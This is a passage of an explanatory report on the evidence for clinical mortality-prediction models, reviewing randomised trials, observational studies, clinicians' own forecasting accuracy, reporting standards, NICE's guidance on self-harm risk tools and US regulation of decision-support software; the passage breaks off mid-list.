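The best test of whether a mortality model helps patients is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether clinicians see its predictions. Such trials are rare. Topol counted 88 published randomised trials of medical AI in 2024 (*When medical AI is lifesaving*), just before the first one designed mainly to reduce deaths appeared. Weaker designs are more common, such as comparing death rates before and after a hospital starts using a model.

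### SUPPORT

The first large test of survival forecasts predates hospital machine learning. SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, enrolled 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five US teaching hospitals, and 47% of them died within six months. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, *JAMA*, 1995) reported the results.

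For two years the researchers only observed. Among the first 4,301 patients, only 47% of physicians knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and staff wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. Better forecasts seemed likely to prompt earlier discussions about resuscitation.

The researchers then randomised physicians by specialty group. Physicians caring for 2,652 patients received estimates of the chance of survival for every day up to six months, the likely outcome of CPR, and the likely disability at two months. A trained nurse also met patients, families and staff to find out what the patients wanted and help them plan. Another 2,152 patients had usual care.

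The forecasts were fairly accurate, with an AUROC of 0.79 in the first phase and 0.78 in the second (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995, *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*). But none of the outcomes the trial targeted clearly improved. The table gives adjusted ratios of the intervention group to the control group, where 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
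| Do-not-resuscitate orders, number or timing | 1.02 | 0.90–1.15 |
| Physicians' knowledge that a patient did not want CPR | 1.22 | 0.99–1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or comatose before death | 0.97 | 0.87–1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00–1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99–1.12 |

*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* lists 11 possible explanations, including that doctors too readily ignored the nurses, that the intervention was "too polite", and that changing individual decisions was the wrong way to improve the care of dying patients.

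Another possible reason is that the forecasts gave doctors little new information. Knaus and colleagues found that physicians' own estimates ranked patients as well as the model did, and combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.82.

### REVEAL-HF

*Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports REVEAL-HF, a trial that tested a prediction without a nurse or any other support. The trial randomised 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven Health System. For half of them, an alert in the electronic record showed clinicians the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year and a risk category, but did not recommend a treatment.

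The model's AUROC was 0.74. In the alert group, 619 of 1,590 patients (38.9%) died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 603 of 1,534 (39.3%) under usual care. From these counts, the rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with the alert, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points lower to 3.0 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Clinicians prescribed the same drugs in both groups, and they implanted defibrillators and referred patients to palliative care equally often.

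Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022) reports that in both groups, patients with higher predicted risk were generally less likely to receive the recommended heart-failure drugs. The alert therefore pointed to patients who might have had more to gain, but their treatment did not change. Some of them may have been too frail for the drugs.

Ahmad told Healio that clinicians do not know what to do with a risk figure unless it comes with a recommendation. He also acknowledged to The Hospitalist that many clinicians may pay little attention to alerts. Adding a recommendation would help if the first explanation is right, but not if clinicians never read the alert.

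A second trial, PROMPT-AHF, suggests that a recommendation is not enough to change prescribing either. Its alert appeared while clinicians were entering orders for patients with acute heart failure and was tailored to each patient's eligibility for the recommended drugs. According to the American College of Cardiology's *EHR Alerts for Management of Acute HF in Hospitalized Patients* (2023), the alert did not increase prescribing, and only one in nine eligible patients left hospital on all four types of drug.

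### Alerts from heart tracings

The trial that prompted Topol's article found fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues randomised 15,965 patients under 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. An AI model used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. Physicians in the intervention group received the AI report, plus a warning message if the risk was high.

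Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group died. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Those patients received more intensive care than high-risk patients in the control group.

The warning threshold was a score higher than that of 95% of the general population. Lin and colleagues note that about 10% of emergency and ward patients were above it, because hospital patients are sicker. If the alert helped only those patients, the two hazard ratios imply that they accounted for roughly half of all deaths. A near-chance model that flagged a tenth of patients would find only about 13% of deaths, so the model in this trial probably ranked patients far better than a near-chance model would.

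The result is still fragile. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference was around 56 deaths, and the confidence interval nearly reaches 1. Most strikingly, cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, or from roughly 19 deaths to two. That drop accounts for only about a third of the deaths avoided, and Lin and colleagues say they do not fully know how the alert prevented deaths. Thirteen of them may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm.

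The trial could have underestimated the benefit because the researchers randomised patients rather than physicians. The same doctor could treat patients from both groups, and a doctor who learned from the warnings might have become more watchful with control patients too.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, identifies this as the only randomised trial it covers that reported a mortality benefit as the primary outcome. No other hospital system has repeated it, so the evidence that a mortality alert can save lives comes largely from this one trial.

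A different ECG alert had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a randomised trial of an AI model that looked for weak pumping of the heart, which doctors confirm with an ultrasound scan. In the alert group, 17.1% of patients had the scan and 4.3% died, compared with 17.3% and 4.5% in the control group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). This alert did not change care, so it could hardly have changed survival. But the two alerts had different purposes, so comparing the trials can't prove that the extra intensive care saved lives in the first one.

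### Predictions that prompt a conversation

Cancer clinics have also used mortality predictions to get doctors to ask patients about their goals and wishes. Manz, Parikh and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (2020), a trial at nine University of Pennsylvania oncology clinics with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts with usual care and the clinics switch to the new approach in random order. Comparing clinics that have switched with those that have not helps separate the intervention's effect from changes over time.

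A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Once a clinic switched, clinicians received three things:

- a weekly email comparing how many of these conversations they had held with their colleagues' numbers
- a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest risk, with a minimum of 10%
- a text message on the morning of each listed patient's visit, unless the clinician had opted out.

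In the first 20 weeks, the share of visits with high-risk patients that led to a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. The adjusted difference was 11.6 percentage points (8.2 to 15.5).

Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the programme for 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients. In the table, an adjusted odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common once the programme began.

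| Outcome | Usual care | With the programme | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, visits with high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% | 2.62 (1.84–3.72) |
| Conversation, other visits | 0.9% | 3.0% | 2.07 (1.52–2.82) |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11–0.57) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54–1.98) |
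| Hospice enrolment before death | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.42 (0.78–2.59) |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% | 1.72 (0.70–4.24) |

The programme's main effect on care was a fall in late cancer treatment, but the size of that fall is uncertain. The unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.70, a much smaller reduction than the adjusted odds ratio of 0.25. Only 24 patients in the usual-care period received late treatment, so the adjustment for clinic and time period was based on little data. Manz and colleagues did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

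#### The model or the reminder?

The model was good at finding patients who would die. By the end of follow-up, 35.2% of high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. The 2,261 high-risk patients included 795 of the 1,417 who died. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have included about 156 of those deaths, and a model with an AUROC of 0.55 would have included about 200.

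The model probably doesn't explain all of the increase in conversations, though. Clinicians held about 900 more conversations during the programme than they would have at usual-care rates, and about 520 of these were at visits with patients the model had not flagged. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about prognosis. The emails, which counted conversations with all patients, may also have encouraged clinicians.

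For about a year before the trial, the clinicians had received weekly emails comparing their numbers with their colleagues'. With those emails alone, the rate was around 1% of visits, so something in the new package made a difference. Manz and colleagues could not separate the effects of its parts, but thought the automatic text reminders might matter most.

A clinician who gets a text about a patient may hold a conversation whether or not the patient is likely to die. Conversations would therefore probably have increased even with a near-chance model, so counting them would not have shown that the model was picking the wrong patients. To measure how much the model's ranking helps, a trial would need a third group of clinicians who get the same reminders about patients chosen at random or by a simple rule such as cancer stage.

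*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested default orders for palliative care consultations among 562 patients with advanced cancer, selected by an automated algorithm in a community oncology network. In the intervention group, the system ordered a consultation by default, and doctors who opted out had to give a reason. In that group, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care, and 6% received cancer drugs near the end of life, compared with 16%. The algorithm had selected the patients in both groups, so the difference came from the default order. The trial can't show whether the algorithm chose patients better than a doctor or a checklist would have.

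The effects in these trials were much larger than in REVEAL-HF, probably because the requested action was clear and easy to take. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* reports three randomised trials with better results than usual care, but also that developers of models with good AUROCs rarely showed that the models changed care.

#### A live alert without a control group

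*Design, EHR Integration and Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support Workflows* (Roberts, Rossi and Zachariah) describes an alert at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, that asked social workers to help inpatients at risk of dying within 90 days complete an advance directive, a document recording their wishes about treatment. The model's AUROC in live use was 0.83 (0.81 to 0.85). Over eight months, 44.1% of flagged patients died within 90 days, compared with 9.8% of all patients in the group. The alert flagged only 34% of the patients who died within 90 days.

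The alert appeared only when a social worker opened the patient's chart, so its results depended on the hospital's routines as well as the model. The study measures how accurate the alert was in use, but it had no control group, so it doesn't show how many patients completed a directive because of the alert.

### Alerts that call a response team

Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical-care staff who come to the bedside when a patient is getting worse. An alert can call this team directly, which avoids the problem of clinicians not knowing what to do with a predicted risk.

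Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the largest recent study of this approach in *NEJM AI*. Rutgers Health summarises it in *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey, before and after the hospitals began using the Epic Deterioration Index, which had an AUROC of about 0.79 in pooled independent tests. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and notified the response team when the score reached the highest category.

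Response teams were called in 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays after the launch, up from 25.3% before it. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death, adjusted for patients' risk, fell by 18%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the alert from the effects of other changes over the same period, such as changes in staffing, treatments and the kinds of patients admitted. The unadjusted death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, and adjustment removed about a quarter of that apparent benefit, so patients after the launch were apparently less ill on the measures in their records. They may also have been less ill in ways that nobody recorded. The score may also have affected who counted as high-risk. If nurses began measuring vital signs more often, more patients with brief, harmless changes could have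 reached the top category, which would lower the death rate in that category without preventing any deaths.

Even if the whole benefit is real, it may not come from the ranking, because the hospitals also trained staff and changed how the teams worked. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Hospitals that install the index without those changes can't assume they would get the same result.

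#### Patients just above and below the threshold

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a stronger design, regression discontinuity, to evaluate the same index in 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. There, an alert led nurses and physicians to follow a shared procedure. The study compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert.

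The alert reduced the risk of a response-team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and the benefit may have been larger or smaller for the sickest patients.

The outcome is also hard to interpret. This study counts a response-team call as a bad event, but the New Jersey programme was supposed to help by increasing calls. A nurse and a physician who deal with a problem together may avoid a call without improving the patient's chance of survival. Deaths are easier to interpret because they count as a bad outcome whatever the procedure.

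#### When clinicians' responses define the groups

A 2026 Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has a more serious problem because it did not randomise patients. Of the 35,627 ward admissions it covered, 2,906 triggered an alert. The researchers compared the 1,409 patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the 1,497 whom they did not.

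Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the second (about 31). The adjusted risk ratio was 0.54 (0.20 to 0.88) for cardiac arrest and 0.65 (0.32 to 0.98) for death in hospital.

These groups differ in more than the response. Patients whose hearts stop soon after an alert may have no time to be reassessed, and so end up in the comparison group. Clinicians may also leave the alert unanswered when a patient is dying and has chosen comfort care, and those deaths would also raise the comparison group's death rate. Statistical adjustment can't remove these differences unless the records describe them. The study does show that just over half of the alerts got no response within a day.

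A randomised trial would solve the problem, and one is planned. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of a cardiac-arrest prediction system in several Korean hospitals. At least one author works for VUNO, a Korean medical software company.

#### Sepsis alerts

Evidence on sepsis alerts has the same gaps. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured what happened in live care. One was a before-and-after study, one followed patients at several centres without randomising them, and one was a cluster-randomised trial, which randomised groups of patients rather than individuals.

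In the randomised trial, at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. That is a useful improvement in speed, but it does not show whether more patients survived, and a hospital that already treats sepsis quickly would have less to gain.

### No trial of a near-chance mortality model

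No published trial appears to have tested a near-chance mortality model. The models with a known AUROC in the trials and before-and-after studies scored between 0.74 and 0.83, so we can't tell from these studies what effect a model at 0.55 would have.

These studies show that accuracy did not determine whether patients benefited when models had AUROCs around 0.78. SUPPORT's model scored 0.78 and had no measurable effect, while the Deterioration Index, with about the same AUROC, was associated with fewer deaths when it triggered a response team. Ranking patients accurately still matters, because with a near-chance model most of the team's visits would go to the wrong patients, however good the team was.

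The earlier hospital example, with 10,000 admissions and 300 deaths, gives a rough idea of how hard a near-chance model would be to test. I assume that each rule flags the top-scoring tenth of survivors, and that responding to a flag prevents 31% of the deaths among flagged patients, as the high-risk result in Taiwan suggests. The last column shows how many admissions a trial would need, half with the alert and half without, for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level.

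| Rule | Deaths among flagged patients | Deaths prevented | Admissions needed in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 30 | 9 | about 1,040,000 |
| AUROC 0.55 | 40 | 12 | about 580,000 |
| AUROC 0.80 | 139 | 43 | about 46,000 |

A trial of the near-chance rule would need about 36 times as many patients as the trial in Taiwan. The rule would prevent 12 deaths and random flagging would prevent nine, so most of the benefit would come from the response to the flags. Showing that the model did better than random flagging would take eight or nine million admissions.

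Researchers could run a much smaller trial by randomising only flagged patients, as Parikh and colleagues did. Under the same assumptions, about 6,700 flagged patients would be enough for the near-chance rule. But that trial could show a benefit even if the model's ranking were useless, because it would measure only whether the response helped. A hospital might then credit the model for a benefit it could have had by sending the team to randomly chosen patients.

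## How well clinicians forecast death and what they ask of a tool

Without a mortality model, clinicians still forecast death when they decide who goes to intensive care or when to suggest hospice. A weak model could be worth using if their forecasts were even less accurate, so clinicians' accuracy is also a baseline.

### Forecasts at referral to intensive care

Ramos, Dias and Forte (2018), in *Physicians’ ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients*, recorded physicians' forecasts when they referred acutely ill patients to intensive care at a Brazilian teaching hospital that was short of beds. Over 2,374 referrals, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.61 for death in hospital, barely above the near-chance range. The patient numbers in the table are calculated from the deaths and percentages in the study and leave out about 270 referrals.

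| Physician's forecast | Patients | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without disability | about 1,724 | 593 (34.4%) |
| Survival with severe disability | about 324 | 215 (66.4%) |
| No survival | about 54 | 51 (94.4%) |

Physicians expected only 54 patients to die and were nearly always right about them, but 859 patients died. About 69% of the deaths were among patients they had expected to recover without disability. Physicians with more expertise did no better.

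Having only three categories probably lowered the AUROC, because more than four in five patients were in the most hopeful category and were all ranked equally. Physicians might have had a higher AUROC if they had given each patient a percentage.

Severity scores seem to do better than physicians, but the comparison is rough. *Multiple organ scoring systems for predicting in-hospital mortality of sepsis patients* reports AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76 for three intensive-care scores. At a single cut-off, which is closer to what the physicians did, the same scores would reach 0.69 to 0.73, and SOFA would reach 0.66. The patients were already in intensive care, where staff had far more measurements than a referring doctor would.

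The scores compare less favourably with physicians when both assess the same patients. In SUPPORT, physicians ranked patients by risk of death as well as the model did. *Predicting ICU survival*, a 2008 paper, describes the established severity scores as usually no better than clinical judgement. Both sources are old. Newer models usually beat the bedside scores, so they may also beat physicians.

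### Survival estimates in advanced cancer

Studies of palliative care often ask clinicians how long a patient will live, and commonly count an estimate as accurate if it is within a third of the actual survival. For someone who lived 90 days, that means any estimate from 60 to 120 days. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* describes a Japanese study of 2,036 patients in which 35% of estimates were accurate and 45% were too long. The estimates still put patients in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between predicted and actual survival.

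Clinicians can also underestimate survival. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists estimated survival for 200 patients. A third of the estimates were accurate, 43.5% were too short and 23% were too long, so shortening every estimate would not fix the errors. The oncologists' confidence in an estimate was not significantly linked to its accuracy. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.79 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.87) for survival to 12 weeks.

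The lowest figures, also in *Prognosticating for Adult Patients*, come from a US hospital study of 222 people with advanced cancer whom doctors had referred to palliative care. The clinicians' AUROC was 0.58 for death within 30 days (0.47 to 0.68) and 0.62 for death within 100 days. All the patients were ill enough to be referred, so their risks were probably similar, which would have made them hard to rank with a model too.

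*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covers 1,833 people with incurable cancer. Doctors and nurses made separate forecasts, then agreed on whether each patient would live for days, for weeks, or for months or longer. The agreed forecast was right 61.9% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week. Nurses' figures were almost the same. As in Brazil, clinicians seldom predicted an imminent death but were mostly right when they did.

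#### The surprise question

Many clinicians find it easier to answer the "surprise question", which asks whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next year. A "no" marks the patient as possibly near the end of life.

*The utility of the surprise question* pools 59 studies with 88,268 answers. Clinicians answered "no" for 71% of the patients who died and "yes" for 74% of those who survived. The review reports an AUROC of 0.79, but yes-or-no answers with those percentages would give 0.73, so the higher figure probably describes a curve fitted through many studies. In *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, which pools 56 studies, both percentages were 69%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69.

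Clinicians using the Surprise Question predicted 84% of deaths among cancer patients but only 49% in emergency departments. *How accurate is the 'Surprise Question' at identifying patients* reports AUROCs from 0.512 to 0.822 in individual studies, so clinicians' forecasts can also be near chance.

Clinicians were right in 82% of that review's 25,718 answers, slightly less often than if they had predicted survival for everyone. But 46% of the patients they flagged died, compared with 16% of all patients, so their answers can still help in planning end-of-life care.

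A model with an AUROC of 0.55 would therefore be a poor substitute for a clinician's answer in most of these settings. It might do nearly as well among very ill inpatients like those in the US study, but only testing both on the same patients could show that.

### Adding a model to a clinician's judgement

Clinicians can also use a model alongside their own forecast. In SUPPORT, combining the two raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. A second forecast adds more when it contains more new information.

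The bell-curve assumptions from the hospital example give a rough upper figure. With d again the distance between the two groups' average scores, the best combination of a clinician and a model whose errors are unrelated has

d² (combined) = d² (clinician) + d² (model).

Combining two unrelated forecasts that each score 0.78 would give a score of 0.86. The combined score in SUPPORT was 0.82, which suggests that the physicians and the model were partly relying on the same signs. The table applies the formula to the Brazilian physicians and to the oncologists.

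| Clinician alone | With a model at 0.55 | With a model at 0.65 | With a model at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

A near-chance model adds almost nothing to either group, even though the formula assumes that clinicians give the model the optimal weight. Clinicians who gave it more weight could easily do worse than they would alone, as the experiments with wrong advice suggest. A weak model at 0.65 could be a real help to the physicians in Brazil if it used information they had not already considered.

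### How many hospitals test their models

About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's account of a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*. Of those hospitals, 92% used models to predict how inpatients' health would develop, and 79% to find high-risk outpatients. The data come from a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association.

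MedTech Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals with models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Local accuracy checks matter because models often do worse in a new hospital. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, so testing is probably least common at hospitals that rely on models built elsewhere.

A later federal brief from ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use it. Most hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three quarters reported that several groups shared responsibility for evaluation. These surveys measure whether hospitals tested their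 models, but not how good the tests were or whether anyone switched off a model that failed.

### How many false alarms clinicians accept

Few studies ask clinicians how many false alarms they would accept. One exception is the work on an ovarian-tumour model that Van Calster and colleagues use as an example. Doctors considered risk thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. At 5%, they would accept up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, and at 40%, up to three for every two cancers treated. At the usual recommendation of 10%, the limit is nine per cancer treated.

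In the earlier example of 10,000 admissions, the near-chance rule raises about 24 false alarms for each death it catches, more than even the most tolerant of those doctors would accept. The rule with an AUROC of 0.80 raises seven. Clinicians answering the surprise question also raise about seven false alarms per death in a group where 5% die, but their task is easier than in the hospital example, where 3% die.

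Van Calster and colleagues note that the risk threshold for acting is often above the base rate when doctors would normally do nothing, and below it when they would normally intervene. The default on an ordinary ward is to give no extra care, so the threshold for a mortality alert would usually be above the 3% base rate, even though a ward might accept far more false alarms than a surgeon if an alarm leads only to another set of vital signs. At a 4% threshold, the near-chance model's net benefit has almost disappeared.

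### What the professional standards require

Researchers have agreed on standards for reporting and judging prediction models, but none sets a minimum AUROC. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models that use regression or machine learning. A paper about a model with an AUROC of 0.52 could satisfy every item. The checklist still helps readers recognise a weak model, because a paper that follows it gives them the details they need to judge the result.

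Many papers leave those details out. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies. Nine followed the original TRIPOD checklist or a similar guideline, and only 11 explained how the researchers chose their sample size.

PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study's design could have distorted its results. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, describe 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. Several concern problems that make mortality models look better than they are:

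- whether every input was available at the time the model was meant to be used, which catches label leakage
- whether the sample was large enough
- whether researchers who had balanced deaths and survivors for training tested the model on data with the original base rate
- whether they checked discrimination, calibration and net benefit.

*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review that used the tool, rated a part of a study at high risk of bias if the answer to even one question about that part was "no" or "probably no".

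Risk of bias is separate from performance. A reviewer could rate a study at low risk of bias for properly measuring an AUROC of 0.52 on thousands of deaths. The models that reached 0.97 from diagnosis codes recorded after discharge would fail the question about whether inputs are available when the prediction is made. A low risk of bias means readers can trust the reported performance, even if it shows that the model is useless. PROBAST+AI also has separate ratings for whether the patients, inputs and outcome match the intended use.

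The most demanding standard for a near-chance model is the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It assesses 32 measures and recommends four results that every study should report. A calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.55 would produce roughly the following:

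| Recommended result | What a reader would see |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.55, close to chance |
| Calibration plot | Predicted and observed risks agree, but nearly all lie close to the base rate |
| Net benefit, with a decision curve | No gain over the two defaults, except at thresholds near the base rate |
| Plot of predicted risks for patients who died and survivors | Two almost identical shapes |

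A developer could make this model look excellent by showing only the calibration plot. Van Calster and colleagues state that good discrimination and calibration alone can't justify using a model in practice. Their ovarian-tumour model had an AUROC of 0.91, yet 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Correcting its probabilities improved the predictions but worsened several popular measures, including accuracy.

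### Why NICE rejects risk scores after self-harm

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also advises against using them to decide who gets treatment or who goes home (summarised in the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*).

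NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included machine learning in its question but found only two usable studies. Both compared assessments by different staff, such as nurses and psychiatrists, and neither compared using a tool with not using one. The committee therefore based its advice mostly on its own experience. It judged that the tools predicted poorly and that services could use low scores to withhold care. It also worried that a fixed risk category could lead staff to miss new dangers. It decided not to call for research on machine learning because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

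Spittal and colleagues later supplied much of the missing evidence. They reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm treated in hospital.

| Outcome and study design | AUROC | Cases flagged | Non-cases left unflagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
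| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

Case-control studies select people with and without the outcome, often in equal numbers, which tends to make models look more accurate. In one Turkish study of 218 people, 45% of whom had attempted suicide, the positive predictive value (the share of flags that were correct) was 83.5%. In a US study of 3.6 million records it was 0.3%, even though a flag from the US model was stronger evidence, since it flagged cases 11 times as often as non-cases, compared with about six times in the Turkish study.

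#### From a moderate AUROC to a low positive predictive value

The **likelihood ratio** of a flag is the share of cases flagged divided by the share of non-cases flagged. Multiplying the odds of an outcome before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. For suicide, the pooled ratio was 9.9, just below the 10 that Spittal and colleagues treat as the minimum for clinical use.

A rare event remains unlikely even when its risk rises tenfold. If 0.7% of 10,000 people die by suicide within a year, that is 70 deaths. The typical model flags 32 of those 70 people, along with about 497 who do not die by suicide. The other 38 deaths are among people it rates as low risk, whose average risk falls only from 0.7% to 0.4%.

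The next table shows the chance that a flagged person has the outcome within a year, for groups with different base rates.

| Likelihood ratio | Suicide, general population (0.01%) | Suicide after psychiatric discharge (0.5%) | Suicide after hospital care for self-harm (2%) | Repeat self-harm after hospital care (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 4.8% | 16.9% | 65.6% |
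| 20 | 0.20% | 9.1% | 29.0% | 79.2% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 20.1% | 50.5% | 90.5% |

The right-hand column looks more promising, but clinicians usually need a forecast for the next few days or weeks, and the base rate over such a short period is much lower. After psychiatric discharge, for example, the risk of self-harm is 6.5% over a year and 2.1% over four weeks.

The pooled results may overstate how well the models perform. If scores followed the bell curves used earlier, a model with an AUROC of 0.69 would flag only about 17% of suicides while leaving 95% of other people unflagged. The difference between this figure and the pooled results may come from the studies' different cut-offs and populations.

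#### Whether a low positive predictive value is enough to reject a tool

A low positive predictive value can also make a tool look less accurate than it is. A 2023 *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* states that suicide tools have a positive predictive value below 5% and are therefore wrong over 95% of the time. That error rate applies only to the people the tools flag. They are right about nearly everyone else, because suicide is so rare.

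A 6% risk could be enough to justify a cheap and harmless action. If a phone call were worth making to anyone with at least a 2% risk, calling the 529 people flagged in the example would be better than calling everyone or no one. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact could be cost-effective if a test flagged at least 17% of cases and left 95% of non-cases unflagged.

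The case against these tools rests on the other decisions a score can affect. A high score can lead to psychiatric admission or close observation, which are expensive and intrusive. If only 6% of patients with high scores die by suicide, most of those admitted or observed would not have died that way. A low score can lead clinicians to withhold care, yet more than half of the people who die by suicide are in the low-risk group. Spittal and colleagues point out that effective help, such as psychological therapy and safety planning, doesn't require sorting patients first. If that help is worthwhile at the average risk of people treated for self-harm, clinicians should offer it to all of them, and using a score could only exclude some.

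Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more optimistic. They found a median AUROC of 0.81 in 29 external validations and identified five models that performed well. They also criticise NICE for relying on two studies, and describe the argument that mental health services already have to ration care, and do so on clinicians' subjective judgement. That objection is fair where places are scarce. But all the studies that developed these models, and all but two of the external validations, were at high risk of bias. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a model with an AUROC of 0.81 that flagged 5% of non-cases would have a positive predictive value of only about 5% for suicide.

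The older scales don't clearly improve on the judgement they would replace either. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* describes a study of people who had harmed themselves. Most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings of risk, and some did considerably worse.

The near-chance mortality rule is much weaker than the tools that Spittal and colleagues consider unfit for use. It flags 13.3% of patients who die and 10% of those who survive, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Death in hospital is more common than suicide, but if 3% of patients die, a flagged patient's risk is only 4%.

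## What regulators require of tools that predict death

No device regulator in the United States, the European Union or Britain sets a minimum AUROC for a mortality model. Developers may have to prove that a tool works, disclose how well it works, or do neither, depending mostly on what the tool is for, what data it uses and how quickly clinicians have to act on it.

A fixed minimum AUROC would be hard to justify, because the AUROC a tool needs depends on what clinicians do when it flags a patient. It would also give developers another reason to push results just above a round number. But without a minimum, a near-chance tool will be kept out of hospital wards only if someone examines the evidence and objects.

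### When software counts as a medical device in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

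1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as test results, diagnoses and published studies.
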